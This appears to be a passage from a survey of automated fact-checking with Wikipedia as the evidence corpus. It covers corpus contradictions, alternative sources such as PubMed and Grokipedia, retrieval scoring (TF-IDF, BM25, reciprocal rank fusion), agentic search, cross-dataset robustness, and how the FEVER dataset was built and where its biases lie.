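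Even with these gaps, the checks could be useful to editors. In December 2025, people using Wikipedia's visual editor made 78,460 edits that added a citation, so checking only half of them would mean about one check a minute. The foundation has considered showing the results to newcomers as they write, or to experienced editors who review recent changes. The findings are also a reason for a fact-checking system to check the cited source before trusting a sentence, particularly a new one.

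### Articles that contradict each other

A fact-checking system usually stops when it finds a passage that supports or refutes the claim, which is reasonable only if the rest of the corpus agrees. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, tested how often Wikipedia is consistent in this way. In one of their examples, a table in the article on the dukedom supports the claim that François de Bourbon-Montpensier became the first Duke of Châtellerault in 1492. But the text of the same article says that he received the title in 1515, and the article on François gives 1492 as his year of birth.

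The team calls a fact inconsistent if any other information in the corpus contradicts it. Proving that a fact is consistent would therefore require reading all of Wikipedia, so "consistent" means only that nobody has found a contradiction.

To search for contradictions, the team built CLAIRE, a program in which a language model alternates between searching Wikipedia and assessing the results, so that information from one passage can guide the next search. It can also look up the difference between two people with the same name or request an explanation of a technical term. It then scores the fact from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be inconsistent, and a person reviews the evidence.

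Semnani and colleagues drew 700 facts at random from a copy of English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 as inconsistent, and people confirmed 23 of those, or 3.3% of the sample. With 99% confidence, the share for all of Wikipedia is between 1.6% and 5.0%, or between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts. They describe 3.3% as a lower bound because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. But the sample could also have contained more contradictions than usual by chance, so 1.6% is the safer minimum.

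Contradictions were most common in history articles (17.7%) and less common in technology (9.4%) and mathematics (5.6%). All three figures are well above the overall rate of 3.3%, so they may not be directly comparable with it, and their ranking is more informative than the percentages themselves.

The same method showed that contradictions in Wikipedia have affected the tests researchers use. In FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that uses Wikipedia's tables as well as its text, 7.3% (plus or minus 0.5 points) of the claims labeled Supported conflict with something else in Wikipedia. Annotators who used a different article could have labeled these claims Refuted. The figure was 4.0% for AmbigQA, a collection of questions and answers based on Wikipedia. A system that finds the conflicting passage may be marked wrong for a reasonable verdict, so small differences between high scores on FEVEROUS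 do not mean much.

To test software on this problem, the team also built a dataset called WikiCollide. They took passages from about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors consider especially important and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to split them into 89,300 facts. An automatic filter kept the 1,880 most likely to be inconsistent. After discarding facts that did not match the original text, annotators labeled the remaining 955 and found 331 (34.7%) inconsistent. The share is this high only because the filter had removed most of the consistent facts.

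Numerical differences accounted for 54.7% of the contradictions, and in 42% of those the numbers differed by one, often in a date. Another 17.5% were logical contradictions. In 10.6% the articles defined a term differently, so both statements could be right. A Refuted verdict based on a one-year difference between two articles may be correct, but there is no good reason to prefer one year to the other without checking the sources.

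CLAIRE, using GPT-4o, had the best fully automatic score on WikiCollide's test facts, with an AUROC of 75.1%. AUROC is the probability that a system gives a randomly chosen inconsistent fact a higher score than a randomly chosen consistent one, so guessing would get 50%. Two simpler methods scored 73.0% and 72.2%. CLAIRE's accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 59.0% for always answering "consistent". It often confused different things with the same name, and treated a rounded number or a fact from another period as a contradiction. The models tested are now about two years old, and current ones might do considerably better.

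CLAIRE was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, and seven said it made them more confident. The study was small, and the researchers had picked articles that they knew contained several contradictions, so editors would find fewer in an ordinary article.

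This kind of search cannot find an error that no other article contradicts. A careful hoax about an obscure person could pass because no other article mentions that person. Copying the encyclopedia on a fixed date adds another risk, because any vandalism in the copy stays in the corpus even if an editor removes it from the live site a minute later.

### Scientific papers and web search as alternatives

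For health claims, a system could search scientific papers directly. In *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification*, Vladika and Matthes (2024) tested the same software on four sets of claims with three sources of evidence: 20.6 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research; 6.6 million Wikipedia articles from May 2023; and the short extracts from Google's search results. They left out claims that experts had labeled Not Enough Information. The table gives the F1 score for supported claims, using the better of two search methods for PubMed and Wikipedia. The last column, calculated from the number of claims with each label, gives the score for answering Supported every time.

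| Origin of the claims | Evidence supplied with the claims | PubMed | Wikipedia | Google | Always Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers (SciFact) | 82.8% | 76.8% | 75.4% | 82.7% | 79.4% |
| Research papers (PubMedQA) | 77.3% | 74.5% | 73.2% | 78.5% | 76.6% |
| Health questions from the public (HealthFC) | 81.9% | 72.0% | 76.5% | 74.5% | 76.4% |
| Tweets about health (CoVERT) | 83.4% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 72.3% | 85.7% |

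Vladika and Matthes conclude that PubMed is better for specialised claims and Wikipedia for everyday ones. This is plausible, but the scores are weak evidence for it, because most are no better than what the software would get by labelling every claim Supported. On the public's health questions, the 76.5% achieved with Wikipedia is almost exactly what that strategy would score. The precision and recall on these questions imply that the software correctly refuted only about 25 of 125 false claims with Wikipedia and about 23 with PubMed, so it is not much use against health misinformation with either source.

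Google's high scores on the first two sets are misleading for another reason. The claims in those sets came from sentences in PubMed abstracts, and Google could find the original sentences. On the other two sets, where the claims came from the public, Google did worse than Wikipedia.

Wikipedia encourages editors to cite systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, and the phrase "systematic review" appeared 89 times in the Wikipedia evidence for the 327 health questions. One question was whether taking vitamin C regularly prevents colds. Wikipedia's article reports that a systematic review by the organisation Cochrane found that it does not, and the software correctly answered Refuted. When it searched PubMed instead, it answered Supported after retrieving a sentence that suggested patients with colds might try vitamin C. That sentence also came from a Cochrane review,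 so the source was good, but the sentence was about treating colds rather than preventing them.

Wikipedia did worse on a claim that macrolides, a class of antibiotics, protect against heart attacks. PubMed had a study linking them to a higher risk, but the Wikipedia search returned a sentence about their chemical structure, which the model judging the claim wrongly counted as support. That model was small by current standards, and Vladika and Matthes had not trained it on these claims, so a current model might avoid the mistake. The results also may not apply to climate science, the other main field for this kind of fact-checking, which has its own dataset of real-world claims, Climate-FEVER.

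### Early public tools

Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper's WikiCheck is one of two tools from 2021 that let anyone check a claim against the live Wikipedia. It finds related articles, compares the claim with each of their sentences, and shows all the results so that users can judge for themselves. It took about six seconds per claim on an inexpensive server, mostly to download articles and convert their sentences into numbers. On FEVER its verdicts were right 57.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the best system in the original FEVER competition. Part of the difference may arise because WikiCheck searched the 2021 site, while FEVER's claims were based on the 2017 copy.

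Chernyavskiy, Ilvovsky and Nakov (2021), in *WhatTheWikiFact*, describe a more accurate tool, which correctly judged 73.2% of FEVER's claims. It shows its confidence in the verdict, the articles it used and the sentences it selected as relevant. Given the claim that Napoleon declared Joan of Arc a national symbol, it retrieved a supporting sentence from the article on Joan and two unhelpful articles. Users could submit claims in English, Bulgarian or Russian, and the tool searched the Wikipedia in that language. But the model that judged claims worked only in English, so the tool first ran Bulgarian and Russian text through Google's translation software, and a bad translation could change the verdict. The paper reports accuracy only on FEVER, which is in English.

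WhatTheWikiFact's possible verdicts were "Truth", "Lying" and "Not Enough Info", but a comparison with Wikipedia cannot show that anyone lied.

Trokhymovych has since joined the Wikimedia Foundation's project on citations, which compares Wikipedia with its sources. A tool that also checked claims against Wikipedia could trace a claim to a Wikipedia sentence and then to that sentence's source, though for many sentences the source would be a book or behind a paywall.

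### AI-written encyclopedias

Systems that search the web may now find Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI model Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of its 885,279 entries and compared them with Wikipedia. 56% of the entries carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some entries without the notice also contained text copied from Wikipedia, including one on the Mejia power station in India that repeated a grammatical mistake, "Commissioned on 1996". A system that finds the same statement in both encyclopedias may therefore have found only one source.

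Where Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia, its sources tend to be worse. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5% of its entries cited at least one website that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi site Stormfront 42 times. The blacklist favours Wikipedia, and Triedman is a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, but separate ratings of website quality gave a similar result. Grokipedia has changed since then. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) notes that all earlier studies used version 0.1, which was much wordier than version 0.2.

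Saeed and Razniewski checked claims from Grokipedia's entries on the subjects of 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia supported 79.1% of the claims, refuted 1.8% and did not settle 19.1%. This test would count Grokipedia's corrections of Wikipedia errors as mistakes. Their second test is fairer because it checked claims against vetted websites other than Wikipedia, which supported 73.4% and refuted 1.7%. Articles that GPT-5 mini wrote from memory on the same subjects did slightly better, with 76.3% of claims supported and 0.7% refuted. Neither test used Grokipedia as the corpus for a fact-checking system, so the results do not show how many verdicts would change if it replaced Wikipedia.

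## Retrieving the evidence for a claim

Wikipedia may contain the sentence that settles a claim, but a fact-checking system still has to find it. The judge cannot read all of Wikipedia for every claim, so the software narrows the text down in stages. It starts with fast methods that can search everything and ends with slower ones that can handle only a few dozen passages.

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, describe a typical recent system:

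1. It cuts the corpus into passages. The 5.4 million pages in FEVER's copy of Wikipedia become 20.8 million passages of two sentences each.
2. It indexes the passages. One index records which passages contain each word, much like the index of a book. Another stores a list of 768 numbers for each passage, which represents its meaning.
3. It scores the passages against the claim using both indexes, merges the two rankings and keeps at most 40 candidates.
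4. It reranks the candidates with a model that reads the claim and a passage together. This is more accurate than comparing them separately but far too slow for 20.8 million passages.
5. It gives the judge at most eight passages, with a limit of 16,000 characters in total.

Short passages give the judge less irrelevant text, but they also separate sentences from their context. For example, the article on the actress Claire Danes includes the sentence "She is married to actor Hugh Dancy, with whom she has one child." A search for "Claire Danes" could miss this sentence because it doesn't contain her name. Pavlíček and colleagues' reranker therefore takes the article's title as input along with each passage.

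### Scoring by shared words

The classic way to score a passage is TF-IDF, a standard method in textbooks such as Manning, Raghavan and Schütze's *Introduction to Information Retrieval* (2008). It rewards passages that share words with the claim, especially rare words. In its basic form, the weight of a word in a text is:

weight = times the word occurs in the text × log(N / n)

Each occurrence of a word has a weight of log(N/n), where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose that in a corpus of 5.4 million pages, "island" appears on 200,000 and "Kauai" on 500. With logarithms to base 10, one occurrence of "island" has a weight of 1.43 and one of "Kauai" has a weight of 4.03.

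The software then compares the claim with each passage:

cosine similarity = sum over shared words of (weight in claim × weight in passage) / (size of claim × size of passage)

The size of a text is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Dividing by size keeps long passages from scoring higher merely because they contain more words. The score runs from 0, when the texts share no words, to 1, when they use the same words in the same proportions. Each matching word adds its weight in the claim multiplied by its weight in the passage, so a match on "Kauai" adds about eight times as much to the sum as a match on "island".

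BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) cover in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, also favours rare words but handles repetition differently:

BM25 = sum over the claim's words of IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L))

IDF measures the word's rarity, f is how often it occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. With common settings of k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length contributes 1.00 times its IDF, and a word that occurs ten times contributes only 2.17 times its IDF. The multiplier never reaches 2.5, so a page can't get to the top of the ranking just by repeating one word. In a passage twice the average length, a single occurrence contributes 0.69 times the IDF.

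Both methods depend on the claim and the evidence using the same words. If a claim states that a drug "inhibits" tumour growth and the abstract uses "suppresses", neither method counts the two words as a match.

### Scoring by meaning, and combining the rankings

Embedding similarity is meant to solve this problem. It uses the same kind of model as claim matching and compares the list of numbers for the claim (c) with the list for each passage (p):

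similarity = (c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … ) / (size of c × size of p)

This is cosine similarity again, with the model's numbers in place of word weights. If each list had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would score 0. A high score means that two texts are about similar things, but they may still disagree. "Kauai is in Fiji" and "Kauai is not in Fiji" may well have a high score.

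Word search is good at finding exact names and numbers, and embeddings are good at finding paraphrases, so many systems use both. BM25 scores and cosine similarities are on different scales, however, and adding them up would make little sense. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed ignoring the scores and using only each document's position in each list:

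fusion score = sum over lists of 1 / (60 + rank)

Suppose passage A is fifth in both lists and passage B is first in one list but missing from the other:

| Passage | Word search | Embedding search | Fusion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5th: 1/65 | 5th: 1/65 | 0.0308 |
| B | 1st: 1/61 | Not in the list | 0.0164 |

A wins easily because it appears in two lists. If B were also in the embedding list, it would have to rank ninth or higher there to overtake A. The constant 60 reduces the advantage of ranking first. Without it, B would win with a score of 1 to A's 0.4. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 after a pilot test in which values from 50 to 90 worked about equally well. In their experiments, fusion beat the best single ranking by about 4% to 5% on average.

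Fusion can push a passage that only one retrieval method finds below passages that are merely on the right subject, and the lower-ranked passage may be the one that refutes the claim. Keeping 40 candidates for the reranker reduces the risk of losing it.

### Claims that need more than one page

Two examples in *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the dataset of that name, show that one relevant page may not be enough to check a claim, and that the evidence may be on an unexpected page.

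The first claim is "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA." The evidence sentence from Wikipedia's article on the riots places them in Los Angeles County but gives no information about the county's population. A sentence in the article on Los Angeles County describes it as the country's most populous. The judge needs both sentences to return Supported, but the claim does not contain the name that links them, Los Angeles County.

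The second claim is "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." The paper's evidence against it comes from the article on Kauai rather than the one on Fiji, and reads "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island." That sentence mentions neither Fiji nor the size of any island, but it refutes the claim by placing Kauai in Hawaii, which the claim does not mention. Thorne and colleagues use the example to distinguish fact-checking from question answering, since a question usually contains the information needed to find its answer, while a false claim may leave out the information needed to refute it.

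About 12% of FEVER's claims need evidence from several pages. Thorne and colleagues' own system, which ranked pages by TF-IDF similarity, found all the pages needed to support or refute a claim for 25.3% of claims when it returned one page, 55.3% with five and 86.6% with 100. Returning 100 pages leaves more work for the next step, which has to pick a few sentences from them. When the system selected five pages and then five sentences, it kept all the necessary evidence for 44.2% of claims.

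Later systems got better at this by using names. According to *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2021), many treat each noun phrase in a claim as a possible article title and look it up, which takes them straight to "Kauai". They then choose sentences with a model trained on pairs of one useful and one useless sentence, often from the same article. Names can still be ambiguous, since "Titanic" may be a ship or a film. The method also doesn't help when the claim omits the name. To check that "Claire Danes is wedded to an actor from England", a system needs the article on Hugh Dancy, but it has to read the article on Danes to learn whom to look up.

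### Searching more than once

Iterative search lets a system use what it has read to decide what to look for next. In one design, called FIRE, a language model reads the claim and the evidence so far and either gives a verdict or writes another search query. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) describes a version that allows five rounds and then requires a verdict based on whatever evidence the model has found. For the Danes claim, the first query could find her husband's name and the second his nationality.

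An agent can also choose where to search. The agent in *ToE* (2026) has eight options at each step, including searching Wikipedia, fact-checking sites, or social media, searching specifically for evidence against the claim, and stopping. Searching for opposing evidence is useful because a query that repeats a false claim tends to find pages that repeat it too.

Tian, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Web Retrieval Agents for Evidence-Based Misinformation Detection*, tested whether such searches improve verdicts. Their main model, which had no internet access, wrote queries, such as one for the price of oil in June 2008. A second model, which was not given the original claim, searched the web and sent back a summary. The main model could repeat this any number of times before answering true or false.

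Tian and colleagues found that, on political statements PolitiFact had checked, search raised the macro-F1 of a January 2024 version of GPT-4 from 58.9% to 71.7%, and that of Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, from 64.1% to 71.3%. Their headline gain of 20 points comes from an older GPT-4 tested on only 100 statements, with a very wide margin of error. On a harder successor to FEVER, search barely changed GPT-4's score (84.7% to 84.6%) and lowered GPT-3.5's from 75.9% to 71.0%. Results on the original FEVER were similar. Tian and colleagues suspect that the models had already learned the relevant parts of Wikipedia in training. If so, searching for a FEVER claim mainly gives readers a source they can check.

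The gains on political claims could have come from finding PolitiFact's own verdicts, since PolitiFact was the agent's most frequent source. When the team blocked PolitiFact's website in a version that searched with DuckDuckGo, GPT-4's score fell from 70.3% to 66.9%, still well above its score without search. But other websites may have repeated PolitiFact's findings, so the test does not show how the agent would do on a claim that nobody has checked.

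Searching Wikipedia lowered GPT-3.5's score on these statements. The model scored 59.3% with no search and about 50% when it searched a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. Searching the open web with DuckDuckGo raised the score only slightly, to 60.3%.

Whether search helps also depends on what the statement leaves out. It helped most when the missing piece was a text, such as a document the speaker referred to. When the location was missing, some models did much worse with search. Tian and colleagues think the models had been treating statements as being about the United States, usually correctly, and that search led them to other places. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the problem with ambiguous posts described earlier, where a system can find good evidence about the wrong person.

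Other evidence on agents is mixed. In *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (2025), removing web search from an agent lowered its accuracy on political statements from 65.7% to 61.5%. Pavlíček and colleagues found that repeated searching used several times as many model calls without clearly improving accuracy.

### The same systems on four datasets

In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on four datasets, whereas researchers often develop a system for one dataset and report its score on that one. AVeriTeC contains real claims and evidence from the web. SciFact has biomedical claims written by experts, which systems check against 5,183 abstracts. ClimateCheck pairs social media claims about the climate with 394,269 abstracts, and ClimateFEVER pairs climate claims with passages from Wikipedia.

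The nine models include random guessing and four classifiers that learn from the wording of claims and never read evidence. Two more are Llama 3.1 language models from Meta, which the team tested with and without evidence. The last two, AIC CTU and Sanctuary, came first and second in AVeriTeC's 2025 competition, which allowed only open models and one minute per claim. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent.

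| Model | Reads evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | No | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Classifier using TF-IDF | No | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Classifier using BM25 | No | 32.1 | 42.3 | 56.9 | 38.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa | No | 37.4 | 42.5 | 60.5 | 32.3 |
| Longformer | No | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.2 |
| Llama 8B | No | 28.6 | 38.6 | 46.5 | 30.1 |
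| Llama 8B | Yes | 39.5 | 41.1 | 28.1 | 36.3 |
| Llama 70B | No | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 70B | Yes | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| Sanctuary | Yes | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.4 | 38.9 |
| AIC CTU | Yes | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

Sanctuary scores far above the other systems on SciFact but does no better than random guessing on ClimateCheck, where the four classifiers that never read evidence rank highest. Their success there suggests that many of ClimateCheck's labels can be predicted from the wording of the claims, so it is little evidence that these classifiers can check facts.

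The ranking also depends on the measure. AIC CTU scored 0.536 on AVeriTeC's official measure, which takes evidence quality into account, while Sanctuary scored 0.220. On macro-F1 for the verdicts alone, Sanctuary led by 11 points.

The ranking of retrieval methods also changed with the dataset. On SciFact, AIC CTU found 73% of the relevant abstracts in its first five results and TF-IDF found 22%. On AVeriTeC, TF-IDF was ahead, with 13% to AIC CTU's 7%. The ranking also changed with the number of results. Within the first 20 on SciFact, TF-IDF found 81% and AIC CTU 75%. A system whose judge reads 20 abstracts might therefore do better with TF-IDF, the older method, but one whose judge reads five would not.

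TF-IDF slightly outperformed BM25 on most measures. Usmanova and colleagues attribute this to BM25's penalty for long documents, but cosine similarity also corrects for length, so their explanation is incomplete.

### When evidence makes verdicts worse

Surprisingly, retrieved evidence can make a model less accurate. When Llama 8B and Llama 70B checked the same claims with and without evidence, the evidence lowered their accuracy on ClimateCheck by 24.4 and 19.4 percentage points, respectively. It raised accuracy by 21.6 and 6.8 points on AVeriTeC and by 3.9 and 20.1 points on ClimateFEVER, and made almost no difference on SciFact.

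ClimateCheck is difficult because people on social media do not write like scientists. A post such as "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast" may share no words with the abstract that supports it, and a keyword search then returns other abstracts.

Usmanova and colleagues repeated the test on small samples with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model. They also tried FIRE-style iterative search, which let the model retrieve a second round of results.

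| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Accuracy on AVeriTeC (63 claims) | Accuracy on ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One TF-IDF search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Up to two searches | 47.6% | 56.4% |
| Evidence selected by people | 87.3% | 70.9% |

One search cut accuracy on AVeriTeC by more than half. The irrelevant passages may have misled the model, but it may also have been following instructions. The Llama prompts printed in the paper define Not Enough Information as a case where the evidence is insufficient to decide. A model that follows such a prompt should give that verdict when the passages are useless, even if it could answer correctly without them. The test counts this as an error, but a fact-checker might prefer it to an unsourced verdict from memory.

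Human-selected evidence helped the Llama models considerably. When it replaced the passages that TF-IDF had found, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points:

| Model | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | +16 | +19 | +14 | +20 |
| Llama 70B | +14 | +18 | +15 | +22 |

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. The gains show that better retrieval would help a great deal, but they probably overstate how much a better search engine could achieve. AVeriTeC's human-selected evidence consists of answers written by annotators, and Pavlíček and colleagues point out that such an answer can state the fact-checker's conclusion. On ClimateCheck, retrieval is not the whole problem. Llama 8B was right on 52.6% of the claims with no evidence and 28.2% with passages found by BM25. If it did about as well with TF-IDF's passages, a gain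 of 14 points would still leave it below its accuracy with no evidence.

Errors in the datasets add further uncertainty. Two Claude models reviewed 40 of the systems' apparent mistakes, and both attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable labels. Usmanova and colleagues therefore advise against reading much into differences of less than about five points. The largest drops and gains are bigger than that, but many gaps in the main table are not, including Sanctuary's lead on ClimateFEVER. The team also left out FEVER itself because it was too large for their computing budget.

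### How much text to supply, and in what order

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* that giving the judge more passages can make its verdicts worse, even when the right evidence is included. This limits how far extra passages can make up for a search that often misses the right one.

Five open models received claims from three datasets, with the correct evidence for each claim hidden in text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. The total length was about 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At each length, the evidence appeared at 11 different positions, from the beginning to the end. Only the amount of irrelevant text and the position of the evidence changed.

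Accuracy generally fell as the text got longer, and it was usually higher with the evidence near the beginning or end than in the middle. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, shows how large the effect can be. On claims from FEVEROUS it was right 62% of the time with no evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. Adding the llama text gave these results, where each range covers the four lengths:

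| Position of the evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Beginning | 69–75% |
| Middle | 52–63% |
| End | 67–76% |

In the worst case, at 16,000 tokens, the model had the correct evidence and did ten points worse than with none.

The exceptions were the two Qwen3 models, which did worst at 4,000 tokens and then partly recovered. The larger one, with 32 billion parameters, was the steadiest of the five and on average did better with evidence than without it at every length and position. All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, so current ones may be less sensitive to position. But an article about llamas is easy to recognise as irrelevant, while passages from a real search are usually about the claim's subject, and some could be mistaken for evidence.

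The results support the usual practice of reranking candidates and passing on only the top few, best first. But if the reranker discards half of the Rodney King evidence, the judge cannot reach a verdict.

### When a search finds nothing

A search can fail because Wikipedia, which has many gaps, lacks the evidence. It can also fail when the evidence is there but uses different words from the claim, is on a page the claim does not name, ranks just below the cut-off, or is dropped during reranking. In every case the judge receives passages that do not settle the claim, so it cannot tell which of these failures occurred.

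Figures for FEVER's original system suggest how often a failed search misses evidence that Wikipedia contains. Suppose that Wikipedia can settle half of all claims, and that the system always detects when its evidence is incomplete. When it retrieves five pages, the system finds complete evidence for 55.3% of the claims that Wikipedia can settle. Out of 1,000 claims, it would therefore fail on about 224 that Wikipedia could settle and on all 500 that Wikipedia could not. About 31% of its failures would be claims for which Wikipedia had the evidence. With 100 pages, that share falls to about 12%.

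A failed search is some evidence that the corpus has nothing on the claim, and stronger evidence when the search is good. But researchers can measure how good a search is only on claims whose evidence they already know, and a new rumour in unusual language may be much harder to search for than those test claims. Repeating the search adds little if the new query resembles the old one, because it is likely to miss the same passages.

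People miss evidence as well. To check the quality of FEVER, Thorne and colleagues asked expert annotators to search all of Wikipedia with no time limit. The regular annotators, advised to spend no more than two to three minutes on each claim, had found 72% of the evidence that the experts found. Much of the rest was redundant; one expert listed 34 extra sentences showing that Akshay Kumar is an actor. But when the team examined 961 system answers that the test had marked wrong, 210 of them included evidence the annotators had missed. Some claims labeled Not Enough Information may also have evidence on Wikipedia that the annotators didn't find in the few minutes they spent searching.

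## Deciding whether the evidence supports the claim

After the search, the judge decides how the few retrieved passages relate to the claim. The verdict depends on the claim, the corpus and the date of the corpus. "Supported" means something like "Wikipedia, as it stood in June 2017, gives strong reason to accept this claim". A later copy could refute the same claim, and both verdicts would be correct.

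Wikipedia can be wrong, out of date or inconsistent, so a label of Supported or Refuted does not prove that a claim is true or false. A label of Not Enough Information is no reason to doubt a claim. "My grandmother was born in Leeds" would get that label whether or not she was. A Refuted label also does not show that the writer meant to deceive, since someone who writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 may have mistyped the year.

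### When one fact rules out another

Thorne and colleagues set the standard of evidence for FEVER by telling annotators to consider only the selected sentences and ask whether these gave "strong reason to believe the claim is true", or stronger reason to believe it false.

Thorne and colleagues give the example of the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Wikipedia describes her as a Colombian singer, but they wanted annotators to choose Not Enough Information, because a person can be a citizen of two countries. Many people would say that the description refutes the claim, but annotators would need more explicit evidence, such as a sentence saying that Canada had denied her citizenship.

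By contrast, a sentence that places Kauai in Hawaii refutes the claim that it is Fiji's largest island, because no island is in both places. A judge therefore has to know which facts exclude each other, and the passages rarely include that information.

The strict rule guards against hasty refutations, but it makes the system less useful. A human fact-checker would probably look for any sign that Shakira was Canadian, find none, and call the claim false. The rule doesn't allow this, because a lack of evidence for a claim doesn't count as grounds for refuting it.

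Facts that everyone knows also need evidence. *CFEVER* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is a Chinese counterpart to FEVER with 30,012 claims. One claim is that Nick Berg went to the Middle East in 2004 to look for business opportunities. According to his Wikipedia article, he went to Iraq, so annotators had to add a sentence from the article on Iraq to show that the country is in the Middle East.

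### The making of FEVER

Thorne and colleagues built FEVER from a June 2017 copy of Wikipedia, drawing sentences at random from the introductions of about 50,000 popular articles. Annotators turned each sentence into short claims, each stating a single fact about the article's subject. They then altered the claims by paraphrasing or negating them, replacing part of them with something similar or dissimilar, or making them more general or more specific. For example, an annotator might negate "Keanu Reeves has acted in a Shakespeare play" by writing that he has never acted in one.

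The result was 185,445 claims averaging about nine words. The false ones are not misinformation in the usual sense, because annotators wrote them on instruction and nobody had posted or believed them.

In a separate step, annotators gave each claim one of the three labels. They knew which article the claim came from but not which sentence. For Supported and Refuted, they also recorded the sentences that justified the label. They could consult any article but saw only its introduction. Not Enough Information was defined to mean that nothing in Wikipedia could settle the claim, but in practice it meant that one annotator had found no answer in the introductions.

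To test consistency, five people labeled each of 7,506 claims. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.68. The team also checked 227 examples themselves and found four wrong labels, though in other cases the recorded evidence was incomplete.

FEVER's main score counts a Supported or Refuted verdict as correct only if the system also returns a complete set of the evidence that annotators recorded. Thorne and colleagues' own system scored 31.87% on this measure and 50.91% when they counted only labels. The difference comes from claims that the system labeled correctly without returning the recorded evidence, sometimes by luck and sometimes because it found good evidence that the annotators had missed.

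Even the 31.87% score slightly overstates how well the system works. A third of the test claims are labelled Not Enough Information, which requires no evidence, so a program that always gave this answer would have scored 33.3%.

A competition followed within months. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that 19 of the 23 teams beat the original system and that the best scored 64.21%. Only 15 beat the program that always answers Not Enough Information. Volunteers then reviewed new evidence that the teams' systems had found for 618 claims, and decided that 87 claims labeled Not Enough Information should have been Supported or Refuted. The organisers had picked claims where many systems disagreed with the label, so the whole dataset's error rate is surely lower.

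Claims labelled Not Enough Information also caused trouble in training. A model learns from claims paired with evidence, but these claims have none, so Thorne and colleagues tried pairing them with a random Wikipedia sentence or with a sentence from the article most similar to the claim. When given the correct evidence, the model trained with random sentences was right on 88.00% of claims, compared with 80.82% for the model trained with sentences from similar articles. In the full system, which had to find its own evidence, the random-sentence model scored 23.53% and the other scored 32.57%. The random-sentence model had apparently learned that any sentence on the right subject settles a claim, and a real search nearly always returns such sentences.

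### Guessing the label from the wording

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) showed in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* that classifiers that saw only the claim were competitive on FEVER with the best systems that read Wikipedia. Negation was one of the clues, since claims that contain it are usually Refuted, as Kazemi, Abzaliev and colleagues (2022) note in *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery*. This happens because the simplest way to make a true sentence false is to add "not". Thorne and colleagues had noticed annotators doing this during trials and had changed the annotation software to discourage it, but annotators evidently still did it often enough for classifiers to exploit.

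In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a language model called RoBERTa correctly predicted 61.50% of FEVER's labels from the claims alone and 88.93% when it also had evidence, where guessing would get 33%. Without the Not Enough Information claims, the figures were 79.09% and 92.24%, and guessing would get 50%. Some of the accuracy without evidence may come from remembered facts rather than the claims' wording, because RoBERTa's training text included Wikipedia.

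Schuster and colleagues responded with a test in which a claim's wording does not reveal its label. *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification* (2020) explains that they rewrote claims so that the label flipped, and rewrote the evidence to match. In an invented example, the claims that a bridge opened in 1932 and that it opened in 1952 are each paired with a sentence giving 1932 and a sentence giving 1952. Each claim is then Supported once and Refuted once, so a classifier that sees only the claim is right half the time. Models trained on FEVER did significantly worse on this test, and a change to the training method partly restored their performance.

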